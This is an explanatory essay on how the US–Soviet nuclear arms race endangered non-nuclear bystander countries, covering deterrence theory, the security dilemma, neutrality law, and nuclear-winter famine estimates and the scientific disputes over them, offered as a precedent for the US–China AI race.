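# Nuclear winter, neutral countries and the superpower arms race: a precedent for the United States–China AI race

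## How can a country be endangered by an arms race it has no part in?

During the Cold War, from the late 1940s to 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union built nuclear arsenals large enough to destroy each other many times over. A full-scale war between them would also have harmed many countries that had no part in the quarrel, by spreading radioactive dust and smoke across the world and cutting off trade on which those countries depended. A bystander country is one that takes no part in a rivalry but could suffer grave harm from it. The position of bystander countries is topical again because the United States and China are competing to build very powerful artificial intelligence (AI), and an AI accident in either country might also harm others.

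### Deterrence and the build-up

An arms race is a competition in which each of two or more states tries to match or outdo the others' weapons. The official purpose of the American nuclear arsenal was deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Robert McNamara, then US Secretary of Defense, gave the classic account of deterrence in his speech "Mutual Deterrence" (1967). He said it depends on "assured destruction", the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still do unacceptable damage to the attacker. The enemy has to believe that enough weapons would survive and that the victim would use them. Attacking would then mean "the certainty of suicide". If both sides have this ability, neither gains by striking first. The balance fails if one side acquires a first-strike capability, the power to destroy the other's weapons before the other can launch them.

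By this reasoning, a fairly small arsenal should be enough. McNamara estimated that 400 warheads of one megaton each (the explosive force of a million tonnes of TNT) would destroy more than a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons of about that size. The whole stockpile peaked in the same year at 31,255 warheads, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). That total includes many shorter-range weapons for use in a particular theatre of war, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too wide for deterrence theory alone to explain.

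Caution is part of the explanation. "Security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case," McNamara told the San Francisco audience, and he had gone further in private. Michael Krepon's *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014) quotes a December 1962 conversation in which McNamara advised President Kennedy to work out how many strategic weapons the country needed, then "double it and buy it". A rival with the same habits will do the same. Each missile that one side buys as a precaution looks to the other like a step towards a first strike, because a long-range missile looks much the same whether its owner means to shoot first or only to shoot back. So the other side buys more too. Missile defences can have the same effect, because if one country can shoot down some incoming missiles, its rival needs more of them to keep retaliation certain. When McNamara tried to explain this to the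 Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit in June 1967, Kosygin was "bemused", according to the National Security Archive (2021), which publishes declassified documents.

Scholars of international relations call the trap the security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, described it as the tendency of policies that make one state safer to make others less safe. One example Jervis gave is a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. If both countries built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off, but if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. Building therefore seemed the better choice, though Jervis noted that the memorandum left out the possibility that neither side would build.

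Jervis thought that rivals could sometimes escape the security dilemma, for instance when defence is easier than attack and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Rosato (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers are always in the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete.

Not everyone accepted that the two arsenals fed each other in this way. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter dismissed McNamara's "action-reaction phenomenon" as a "portentous tautology", and Harold Brown, later defence secretary, remarked that the Soviets built up whether the Americans built up or slowed down. The warhead counts fit Brown's view better than McNamara's. By 1986 the American stockpile had fallen to 23,317, while the Soviet one had kept growing. *Nuclear Numbers, Then and Now* (Vaynman and Williams, 2005) puts the Soviet peak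 at more than 40,700 that year. But warhead counts are an incomplete measure. Krepon's Arms Control Wonk essay finds action and reaction clearest in new kinds of weapon, such as missiles that carry several warheads to separate targets. The dispute makes little difference to a bystander, since on either account Washington and Moscow made the decisions.

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the world total peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. The Soviet, American and world figures come from separate counts and do not quite add up, and Moscow has released very little about its stockpile. By the start of 2026 the total had fallen to about 12,187, with most of the decline in the 1990s. About 9,745 of these warheads are in military stockpiles for potential use, and that number is rising again. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda,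 2026) puts it roughly 130 higher than a year earlier. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

Kristensen and Norris (2013) calculated in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) had built about 97 percent of all nuclear warheads ever made. In 2026, Russia and the United States still hold about 86 percent of existing warheads.

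### Where a country can stand

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. France, for example, decides for itself whether to keep its weapons.

Germany has no nuclear weapons of its own, but it belongs to NATO, the American-led alliance, and relies on the American arsenal for protection. It also hosts some of the 100 or so American nuclear bombs that Kristensen and colleagues count in Europe. As an allied non-nuclear state, Germany has accepted some of the danger in return for that protection, and it has at least a voice in the alliance.

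A neutral state such as Switzerland stays out of a war and has legal rights and duties as a result. The Hague Conventions of 1907 forbid the warring parties to march troops across its territory, and forbid it to let them. These rules deal with soldiers, ships and borders, and their drafters had no reason to consider smoke in the upper atmosphere.

Indonesia is non-aligned, a political choice that applies in peacetime as much as in war. It hosted the 1955 Bandung conference of Asian and African states, where the idea of a non-aligned group took shape. The Non-Aligned Movement held its first summit in Belgrade in 1961, largely on the initiative of the Yugoslav president, Josip Broz Tito. Its members wanted to avoid becoming "pawns in the struggles between the major powers", a phrase quoted in *Non-Aligned Movement (NAM)*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research group in Washington.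 Members could not belong to a multilateral military alliance that grew out of great-power conflict, or lend a foreign power a base for such a conflict. The movement did not forbid nuclear weapons, and India, one of its founders, later built a bomb.

Nearly all the countries without nuclear weapons have promised to stay that way by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Its preamble, published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, begins with the devastation that nuclear war would bring "upon all mankind". The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. These five promise not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. The other parties promise not to acquire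 them and accept international inspection of their nuclear materials, but keep the right to civil nuclear energy. Article VI requires all parties to negotiate in good faith to end the arms race "at an early date" and bring about nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline. Roscini, in *On Certain Legal Issues Arising from Article VI of the Treaty*, calls it perhaps the treaty's most ambiguous provision and notes that the nuclear-weapon states resisted including any disarmament clause. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

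The parties still argue over this bargain at regular review conferences. The May 2026 conference ended in deadlock over Iran, the third in a row to fail over a regional issue (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found the parties still divided over disarmament, the spread of weapons and the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

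### Four ways the harm arrives

The most direct danger is a nuclear explosion on the bystander's own soil. A missile may go astray, or a country at war may strike a neutral port or airfield to keep its enemy from using it. The risk is much greater for a state that hosts foreign forces, such as Germany, than for one that does not, such as Indonesia. The blast and fire would wreck a city and its surroundings, but the damage would be local.

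Fallout from a nuclear explosion can cross borders. An explosion near the ground sucks up soil and debris, which become radioactive and drift with the wind. The heavier particles land within about a day, over an area that can stretch for hundreds of kilometres, and could expose people in neighbouring countries to dangerous doses. The finest particles rise high enough to circle the globe, but they settle over months or years in much weaker form, so fallout is mainly a regional danger. It has hurt outsiders even in peacetime. In March 1954, an American test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone.

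A nuclear war can reduce sunlight around the world. Burning cities produce soot, and the heat of very large fires can help lift it into the upper atmosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot then spreads around the world, absorbs sunlight and cools the ground below, and crops fail even in places far from any missile strike. Scientists call a severe case nuclear winter. The astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues brought the idea to the public in 1983. Their main advance was to take account of the soot from city fires. *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict*, a history written for NTI (Malhotra and Jaworek, 2023), reports that the Pentagon's own nuclear experts admitted, with some chagrin, that they had never considered it. The history cites estimates that a regional nuclear war would affect more than two billion people and an American–Russian war as many as five billion,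 most of them in countries outside the area of immediate destruction.

The prospect of nuclear winter changed who seemed to be in danger. In 1985 J. J. Gertler, an analyst at RAND, a research institute that advises the US military, wrote that "third nations" were "for the first time placed at direct risk in a superpower nuclear conflict". "First time" is a little strong, because people already knew that fallout could reach other countries. But fallout thins out with distance, and Gertler's point was that a country on the far side of the world could now expect serious harm from a war fought entirely elsewhere.

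The collapse of trade would be global too. A war between NATO and Russia would involve several of the world's largest grain exporters, as well as much of its banking, shipping and drug manufacture. Countries that import wheat, fuel or fertiliser would run short even if the weather didn't change. Malhotra and Jaworek point to the disruption caused by a single ship stuck in the Suez Canal, and to disaster plans that assume help will come from "elsewhere", which might not be possible after a large nuclear war. The climate and trade effects would also make each other worse, because a country whose harvest fails normally buys food abroad. Researchers have paid comparatively little attention to these knock-on effects since the Cold War, so their size is hard to judge.

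### The complaint

The people who bear this danger did not choose it, cannot end it and pose no similar danger in return. Indonesians and the Swiss had no vote on the size of the American or Soviet arsenal. Their governments can call for disarmament at the United Nations, but only the states that own the warheads can dismantle them. Switzerland has no means of ruining the harvest in Kansas or Ukraine, and as a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty it has promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In the same treaty, the nuclear-weapon states promised to negotiate on disarmament but set no deadline.

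The complaint fits some non-nuclear countries better than others. German governments chose their alliance and wanted its protection. India was once clearly a bystander but can now put others at risk itself. More countries rely on nuclear weapons than the nine that own them. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), 42 countries are raising the role of these weapons in their defence, while a growing majority of states see them as a threat to everyone's security.

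Defenders of deterrence answer that it benefits bystanders too. If fear of retaliation kept the United States and the Soviet Union from fighting, it also spared Indonesia and Switzerland fallout, lost harvests and broken trade. In a 1967 document since published by the National Security Archive, Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who advised the US government on arms control, called mutual deterrence an "unpleasant code by which to live" but added that "it has worked".

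## How would a war between other states starve countries that stayed out of it?

Most of the people killed by a large nuclear war would probably starve, and more than half of those would live in countries that nobody had attacked. This follows from the most detailed estimate so far, in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* by Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022). They ran a climate model with six different amounts of soot, used the resulting weather in models of crops and fisheries, and calculated how much food each country would have in the second year after the war. The famine would have both physical and political causes, and in the smaller wars much of the harm would come from the political ones.

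### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear weapon that explodes over a city starts fires across a wide area at once. If the fires merge into a firestorm, a column of hot air carries the smoke high up. Sunlight then heats the black soot in the smoke, which warms the air around it, and the warm air rises and carries the soot into the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather. The soot can stay there for years while winds spread it over both hemispheres.

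Scientists have seen sunlight lift smoke into the stratosphere on a small scale. The sun heated smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 and Australian ones in 2019 and 2020, and the smoke rose high into the stratosphere, where it travelled round the world and lasted for many months. Those fires put up at most 0.02 teragrams of soot (a teragram, or Tg, is one million tonnes), while the smallest war that Xia and colleagues considered would put up 5 Tg. The fires are therefore good evidence that smoke can rise this way, but little evidence of how much soot a war would send up. Scientists still dispute how much soot burning cities would produce. Xia and colleagues don't try to settle this, but assume six amounts and estimate how each would affect the food supply.

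In the 5 Tg case, sunlight reaching the world's cropland falls by about 10 watts per square metre, and the air above it cools by up to 1.5°C. In the 150 Tg case, sunlight falls by 130 watts per square metre and the air cools by up to 14.8°C. As a rough comparison, the whole planet was about 5°C colder than today in the last Ice Age. The cooling peaks within a year or two and lasts for more than a decade. Rainfall also decreases, especially in regions that depend on the summer monsoon.

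Cold harms crops mainly by delaying ripening. A plant needs a certain amount of accumulated warmth to ripen, so in a cooler year it may not ripen before the growing season ends. Countries barely warm enough to grow grain therefore lose far more than warm ones. In the second year of the 27 Tg case, calories from main crops and sea fish fall by 96 percent in Canada and 14 percent in Indonesia. Averaged over the world and the first five years, crop calories fall by 7 percent in the 5 Tg case, a bigger shortfall than any since the United Nations food agency began keeping records in 1961. The loss reaches about 50 percent at 47 Tg and about 90 percent at 150 Tg. Fish catches fall less than harvests do, but wild sea fish supply only about half a percent of the world's calories, too little to make up the loss.

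Because latitude matters so much, the countries that fight are not always the ones whose harvests suffer most. The 27 Tg case is a war between India and Pakistan. In its second year, crop and fish calories barely change in India and rise by 24 percent in Pakistan. They drop by 84 percent in Russia and 67 percent in the United States, the two largest nuclear powers, which are bystanders in this war. These figures cover only the effects of the weather and leave out the bombs, which would wreck farming in India and Pakistan by other means.

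### From failed harvests to hunger

After a nuclear war, a country with a poor harvest might find nobody willing to sell it food. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) notes that exporters quickly restricted food exports during much smaller shocks: the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008, the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Bans by a few large exporters can lead others to impose their own.

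Xia and colleagues assume for their main results that all international food trade stops, people eat all stored food during the first year, the population is that of 2010, and farmers don't switch to hardier crops. In their model, each country gives as many people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day, enough to live and work on while underweight, and everyone else gets nothing. The "people without food" in the results are those who get nothing. Their number shows how many people the food supply could not support at that ration. It is not quite a forecast of deaths, since no real country would share food out so neatly.

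The totals also depend on an assumption about livestock, which eat a great deal of grain that people could eat instead. Xia and colleagues model three responses. In the first, farmers keep their livestock as before. In the second, farmers slaughter all their animals in the first year, and people get half the grain the animals would have eaten. In the third, people also get half the feed grain, but farmers use the other half to keep some of the animals. The published totals use the third response, which leaves the fewest people hungry when trade stops.

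| Soot (Tg) | Weapons on cities | Direct deaths (millions) | Without food, trade stopped (millions) | Without food, trade continuing (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotonnes | 27 | 255 | 4 |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotonnes | 52 | 926 | 626 |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotonnes | 97 | 1,426 | 1,162 |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotonnes | 127 | 2,081 | 1,861 |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotonnes | 164 | 2,512 | 2,353 |
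| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotonnes | 360 | 5,341 | 5,321 |

The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan. The last is a war between the United States, its allies and Russia. In the smallest war, hunger threatens about nine times as many people as the bombs kill, and in the largest about fifteen times as many. The two columns can't simply be added, because Xia and colleagues don't subtract the dead from the population that needs food.

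In the top row, the 5 Tg case, 255 million people go without food if trade stops, but only about 4 million do if it continues. Stopping trade would be a disaster even in a year with no war. On the 2010 figures, countries relying on their own produce could feed only 94.8 percent of the world's people, which leaves out roughly 350 million. The table's figure is lower because it also assumes that people eat half the grain normally fed to animals. So the famine in the 5 Tg case comes almost entirely from the loss of trade, which the soot might cause by frightening governments into closing their borders.

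By the bottom row, trade seems to make no difference, but this is partly because of how the calculation works. In the tables with trade, each country appears to keep its usual balance of imports and exports while its food supply shrinks in line with its own harvest. No country sends extra grain to the places where people are hungriest.

### Separating bystanders from belligerents

In the 150 Tg case, about 3,200 million of the 5,341 million people without food, or 60 percent, live in countries on which no bomb falls. This figure is calculated from the national tables that Xia and colleagues published with their study. The case assumes attacks on seven countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. Together they account for the other 2,140 million, of whom 1,361 million are in China. By the end of the second year, 99 percent of the population of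 the attacked countries has no food, compared with about 70 percent in the rest of the world.

Some of the remaining 3.2 billion people live in countries that are not strictly bystanders, such as Italy and Poland, which belong to NATO, and India, which has nuclear weapons. Excluding the other four nuclear-armed states removes about 890 million people, and excluding the remaining NATO members removes about 390 million more. That leaves around 1.9 billion people in countries outside NATO that have no nuclear weapons. The count also depends on the scenario's choice to make China a target. If a war between the United States and Russia spared China but produced the same soot, China's people would starve as bystanders, and the 3.2 billion would rise to almost 4.6 billion.

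The totals also don't show the large differences between countries. The next table uses the same middle response on livestock. In each pair, the first number applies if trade stops and the second if it continues.

| Country | Population in 2010 (millions) | Without food at 5 Tg | At 47 Tg | At 150 Tg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 7.8 | 3.1 / 0 | 6.1 / 4.7 | 7.8 / 7.8 |
| Egypt | 78.1 | 0.4 / 0 | 21.3 / 0 | 65.8 / 57.9 |
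| Indonesia | 240.7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 15.0 | 122.7 / 132.5 |
| Argentina | 40.4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 18.1 |
| Australia | 22.4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Egypt, a founder of the Non-Aligned Movement, is one of the world's major wheat importers. With 47 Tg of soot, the calories from its own crops and fish fall by only about a fifth. The tables show no Egyptians without food if imports continue, but 21 million without food if they stop. With 150 Tg, Egypt's own output falls by 83 percent, and most of its people starve even if imports continue.

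Argentina shows the same problem from the exporter's side. At 150 Tg it could feed all its people by keeping its harvest at home, but 18 million of them would go hungry if it kept exporting as usual. In the United States, 45 million people would starve at only 27 Tg if trade continued, and none would if it stopped. No elected government is likely to let that happen. Banning food exports would be reasonable for either country but catastrophic for importers such as Egypt.

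Australia has enough food in every scenario, and at 150 Tg its output of crops and fish rises by 24 percent. Xia and colleagues attribute this to wheat, which supplies almost half of Australia's calories once trade stops. The type of wheat in their model grows better in cooler weather, and much of Australia is already hot. They add that many refugees from Asia and elsewhere would probably come to Australia and New Zealand. Australia might also be attacked. *Lets plan now* (1987), a comment in the New Zealand newspaper The Dominion, cited an official report that found three communications facilities in Australia would be high-priority targets.

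The figures for individual countries are too uncertain to rely on heavily. At 150 Tg, the tables show the Gambia's output rising by 843 percent, which is surely an artifact of the method. Each grid square in the climate model is some 200 kilometres across, several times the width of the Gambia. The world totals are more reliable, but they also depend on one climate model (the Community Earth System Model, run once for each case above 5 Tg), one crop model and one fishery model. The crop model covers maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and the researchers apply the average loss in those four to all other crops.

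The model leaves out killing frosts, extra ultraviolet light from a damaged ozone layer, and shortages of fuel or fertiliser, which makes the famine look too small. Other omissions make it look too large, because farmers would surely try other crops and some countries would keep trading. Nobody knows how these errors balance out. Xia and colleagues found that their crop model gave a smaller loss in the 5 Tg case than six others did, so if anything it understates the loss there. They had no such comparison for the larger wars, and most crop models are designed for today's climate or a warmer one.

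### How much of the famine depends on the survivors

The world grows much more food than people eat. Households throw away about a fifth of their food, and most maize and soybeans go to animals. Xia and colleagues calculated how far this surplus would go if the survivors shared all their food equally worldwide.

With livestock and waste as they are today, equal sharing would give everyone enough food for normal activity after a 5 Tg war. Halving household waste would do the same at 16 Tg, and ending it would give everyone enough to survive at 27 Tg. If people also ate all the crops now fed to animals, there would be enough for everyone even at 47 Tg, the same war that leaves 2.5 billion people without food when borders close. At 150 Tg, too little would grow to feed everyone, however it was shared.

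Sharing on that scale is unlikely. Between 720 and 811 million people were undernourished in 2020, when food was plentiful, and countries worried about their own supply would probably not share more. Still, the calculation shows that for anything up to a fairly large war, how many people starve and where would depend on both the shortage the warring states caused and how the surviving states, including many that stayed out of the war, shared the remaining food.

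### What earlier studies told bystanders

Governments knew that nuclear war would endanger trade before anyone knew about the effects of the soot. In 1975 the United States government published *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*, which considered the effects on countries not under direct attack. It warned that a growing share of humanity relied on imported food and could face disaster if farming and transport collapsed in the grain-exporting countries. Poor countries would also lose their suppliers of medicine, fuel and machinery. They could not expect help from the industrial powers that had fought the war, because those powers would be competing with them for whatever was left.

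*Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War* was far off on the climate. It estimated that a 10,000-megaton war would throw up about 25 billion cubic metres of rock and soil, roughly twice as much as the volcano Krakatoa did in 1883. It judged that this dust was unlikely to cause a worldwide climate disaster, since no eruption had ever caused one. It treated the loss of ozone, the gas in the stratosphere that blocks most ultraviolet light, as a greater concern, and cited an estimate that the northern hemisphere could lose 30 to 70 percent of it. It didn't consider smoke from burning cities at all, though it did acknowledge that different effects might combine in unexpected ways.

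After the nuclear winter papers of 1983, the international Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE) set out to check the whole chain of effects. Harwell and Harwell (1986), in *Nuclear Famine*, describe the two-year project, in which about 100 physical and atmospheric scientists worked with 200 specialists in farming and ecology, from more than 30 countries. Food had become a central concern, and a chapter by Cropper and Harwell (1985), *Food Availability After Nuclear War*, studied the food supply of 15 nations. Xia and colleagues (2022) adopted the chapter's method, which assumes that trade stops and that each country then feeds as many people as it can. Their main advance is coverage, as they give a figure for nearly every country. They also use a crop model, where the earlier researchers relied mostly on judgement and simpler calculations. In their summary, the SCOPE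 scientists complained that public understanding had lagged behind the findings, and feared that governments were still basing policy on obsolete analyses.

*Compensation linked to 'nuclear winter' study*, a press report from August 1986, says that New Zealand's prime minister, David Lange, was setting aside $125,000 for a six-month study of what a northern war would do to the country's environment, economy and society. The money came from French compensation for the 1985 bombing of the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior by French agents in Auckland harbour. The worst result would be that everyone in New Zealand would die too, "but at longer notice", and the best Lange could hope for was facts showing that New Zealanders might survive.

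The researchers Wren Green, Tony Cairns and Judith Wright drew on 300 industry experts and officials, a public survey, and role plays with ordinary citizens, according to New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre (PHCC). Their conclusions, published in 1987, were fairly hopeful about food. *Drastic effect on agriculture* (1987) reported that they expected New Zealand's nuclear winter to be "mild" compared with the Northern Hemisphere's. Frost would hurt Central Otago and pasture would suffer in Southland, both in the far south, but the loss of food would probably not put people at risk of starvation.

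The figures from 2022 are bleaker for the worst war but don't really contradict this. At 150 Tg, New Zealand's crops and fish lose 61 percent of their calories. Everyone still eats if farmers keep their livestock, but under the middle response 1.1 million of 4.4 million people go without food, because the calculation also halves the output of cattle and sheep that live on grass. A New Zealand government would have no reason to make that cut, and the general rule of eating the animals' food would be bad advice there.

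New Zealand might well be short of nearly everything except food. A policy brief from the Toda Peace Institute, a peace research organisation, revisits the 1987 study and adds energy, transport, health, finance and communications to the list of areas where a neutral country is vulnerable. A country can produce plenty of milk and grain and still have no diesel to transport them.

### What a bystander could do for itself

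Rivers and colleagues studied how far preparation could reduce the 150 Tg famine. Most of them work for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which exists to promote such preparation, so their optimism deserves some scrutiny. They modelled the food supply month by month for ten years and calculated what share of the world's people could get 2,100 kilocalories a day in the worst month.

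With no trade and no change in behaviour, the figure is 15 percent, close to the earlier result. Countries can raise it by using existing food differently. It rises to 29 percent if they waste less and turn most animal feed and biofuel crops into food, to 37 percent if they also ration their stores to last into the coldest years, and to 51 percent if they also follow a strict rule of feeding people before using any food for animals or fuel.

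To feed more people, the world would need foods that depend less on the weather, and Rivers and colleagues consider five. Farmers in the tropics could switch to crops that tolerate cold, such as potatoes and sugar beet, or grow crops in simple plastic greenhouses. Coastal countries could farm seaweed. Paper mills could make sugar from wood and other plant fibre, and new factories could grow edible bacteria on natural gas. Together, these raise the share of people fed to 68 percent without trade and 109 percent with it, slightly more than everyone needs. Trade helps much more here than in the tables by Xia and colleagues because this model pools the world's food and sends it wherever it is short.

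Rivers and colleagues call this a best case, and it would be very hard to achieve. The seaweed farms would need about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, roughly 300 times what the world made in 2016. The model also leaves out the loss of trade in fertiliser, seeds and fuel, and any damage to power grids, ports and factories, even though its scenario has 4,400 warheads hitting cities in several of the main industrial countries. The result shows that physics and biology don't make the famine inevitable, but it is much less clear whether governments could organise such an effort in the middle of a catastrophe.

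A single bystander country can still do a good deal to prepare. Before a war, it could pass a law that lets it divert feed grain and biofuel crops to people, since farmers and fuel companies may have no commercial reason to do so in the first six to twelve months. It could also plan rationing, stockpile food and keep seed for hardier crops. Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands switched from cash crops and animals to staple crops at short notice in the Second World War, and rationing in Britain improved the diet of the poorest. Agreeing in advance to keep trading food is probably the most valuable step, but no country can take it alone.

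Preparation would help some countries more than others. Nigeria has small food stores and a late growing season, so without trade most of the new foods would arrive too late to help. Switzerland would lose 99.9 percent of its crop and fish calories at 150 Tg of soot, so it would have little left to ration after the first year and would depend on factories and imports to survive. Australia and Argentina need to prepare far less, and other countries would depend on their willingness to sell food.

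Rivers and colleagues put the cost of the necessary research and pilot plants at $30 million to $300 million. That is small by the standards of defence budgets, though it would still be bystanders paying to protect themselves from other people's weapons. Few have tried. The 1987 report urged New Zealand to prepare, and Green later told the NZ Herald, in much ruder words, that nothing had happened. In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Putin and the Bomb*, were still asking the New Zealand government to begin with a national risk assessment. That December Green brought out an updated version of the old report, *Nuclear War: Are we prepared?*

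## How certain is nuclear winter, and does the complaint depend on it?

Scientists broadly agree that enough soot in the stratosphere would make the Earth dangerously cold. They disagree about whether a nuclear war would put enough there, and no experiment can settle the question. But a bystander country can have a serious complaint without certainty, because even a 10 percent chance of severe nuclear winter would expose many of its people to a risk of starvation. Some related arguments hold only if the probability is higher.

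### The forecast softens, 1982 to 1986

In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks argued in "Twilight at Noon" that smoke from burning forests and oil fields could block much of the sunlight after a nuclear war. The following year Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan added the smoke from cities in a paper known by their initials, TTAPS. They calculated that a war of several thousand megatons could lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. They thought even 100 megatons could cause months of frost if the bombs fell on cities.

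The simple TTAPS model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no seasons and no winds to carry warmth inland from the sea. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, used a three-dimensional model that included both. In "Nuclear Winter Reappraised" (1986), they reported that summer temperatures on the northern continents would fall by about 10°C, for months rather than years. They thought "nuclear fall" was a better name. They considered human extinction extremely unlikely and saw no sharp threshold, at 100 megatons or any other level, at which severe effects would begin.

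This was a big correction, but 10°C in July is still enough to ruin a harvest. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, writes that the large official studies of the 1980s similarly toned down the most extreme forecasts but kept the conclusion that a superpower war would be a climatic catastrophe.

Interest in nuclear winter faded after the Cold War and revived with *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock, Oman and colleagues, 2007), which modelled a war fought with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. It found less cooling than in a superpower war, but the cooling lasted for years because strong subtropical sunlight heated the smoke and lifted it very high. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills, Toon and colleagues, 2014) put the soot from such a war at about 5 Tg and calculated that it would destroy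 20 to 50 percent of the ozone over populated areas.

These studies are not fully independent. Toon worked on TTAPS and both later papers. Alan Robock, a climatologist at Rutgers University, worked on the later two and on the famine estimates by Xia and colleagues, which use the same climate model as Mills and colleagues. Several papers from one group are weaker evidence than the same result from several separate groups, though the overlap is no reason to think the studies are wrong.

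### A chain of uncertain numbers

To estimate how much soot would reach the stratosphere, researchers multiply four numbers:

area burned × fuel per square metre × soot per kilogram of fuel × share of soot that gets there

Errors in such a chain also multiply. If each of the four numbers could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the result could be wrong by a factor of 16 in the worst case, when all the errors point the same way.

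The area burned depends first on the targets. Ossoff (2016) complained that climate scientists had made debatable assumptions about how states would use their weapons, and wanted them to work with military strategists. A National Academies committee found in its report for the US Congress, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), that some earlier studies had the warring states firing all their weapons. The committee thought about half of each arsenal more likely, and its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, compared with 4,400 in the 150 Tg case in the last section. If each warhead produced as much soot as in that case, 2,000 would produce about 68 Tg. The real figure could well be lower, since many warheads would probably hit missile silos and bases, where there is little to burn. But 68 Tg is more than in the 47 Tg case, which left 2.5 billion people without food when trade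 stopped.

The amount of fuel is harder to estimate in cities than in forests. Modern buildings contain more concrete and plastic than the wooden houses of Hiroshima. The blast can blow out flames or bury fuel under rubble, but it can also leave smouldering debris that starts new fires. Nobody knows how much firefighters could do.

Fires are most likely to merge into a firestorm where fuel is plentiful and winds are light. With less fuel, the wind is more likely to drive the fire forward as a front, and the smoke tends to stay lower.

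The National Academies committee calls the amount of soot that rain would wash out of the air a major unknown. The amount depends on the size and shape of the soot particles and on what other chemicals coat them.

Estimates of how long the soot stays up also differ. Mills and colleagues calculated that it would take 8.7 years to fall to about 37 percent of its original amount, a measure called the "e-folding time". Earlier studies had put this at 4 to 6.5 years. After ten years, about 32 percent of the soot would remain under the longer estimate and 8 to 21 percent under the shorter ones, a large difference for a country trying to ration its food.

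Where a nuclear war happens may matter as much as its size. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) reports new modelling by Zhihong Zhuo's team at the University of Quebec in Montreal. The team found that a fairly small war between India and Pakistan could do as much damage to the ozone layer as a larger one between the United States and Russia.

### The weapons laboratories disagree

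The sharpest recent challenge came from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) studied the same war as Mills and colleagues, with 100 weapons of 15 kilotonnes each, and modelled each stage from the fireball to the global climate. They found small, short-lived temperature changes, mostly around the Arctic, and no nuclear winter.

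The two groups gave similar estimates of how much soot would go up. Mother Jones' *Even a Small Nuclear War Could Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019) gives about 4 million tons for Los Alamos and up to 5 million for the earlier work. In the Los Alamos model, though, the soot doesn't stay up. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares the two studies and attributes their opposite conclusions to differences in the source of the soot and the type of fire.

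Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected in 2019 that Los Alamos had simulated the wrong kind of fire. It had based its fuel load on a suburb of Atlanta, which has much less to burn than a dense city in India or Pakistan. Its fire spread along a line, as most forest fires do, whereas the fires at Hiroshima started all over the city at once and then merged. The simulation covered only 40 minutes. It also used dry air, so it left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud, which can push smoke higher.

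The Los Alamos team answered in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), after rerunning the model with a range of fuel loads. With a very heavy load, and a method that by the team's own account greatly overstates the soot, the fires produced about 24 Tg of soot, of which only about 1.5 Tg, or 6 percent, rose high enough to matter. The critics had also said that winds of 6 to 8 metres per second in the lowest layer of the atmosphere were too strong for a firestorm. Los Alamos replied that its surface winds were only 2.4 metres per second, so the two sides seem to have been quoting winds at different heights. The team agreed that the effect of clouds needed more work, which could change the result in either direction because clouds lift smoke and also rain it out.

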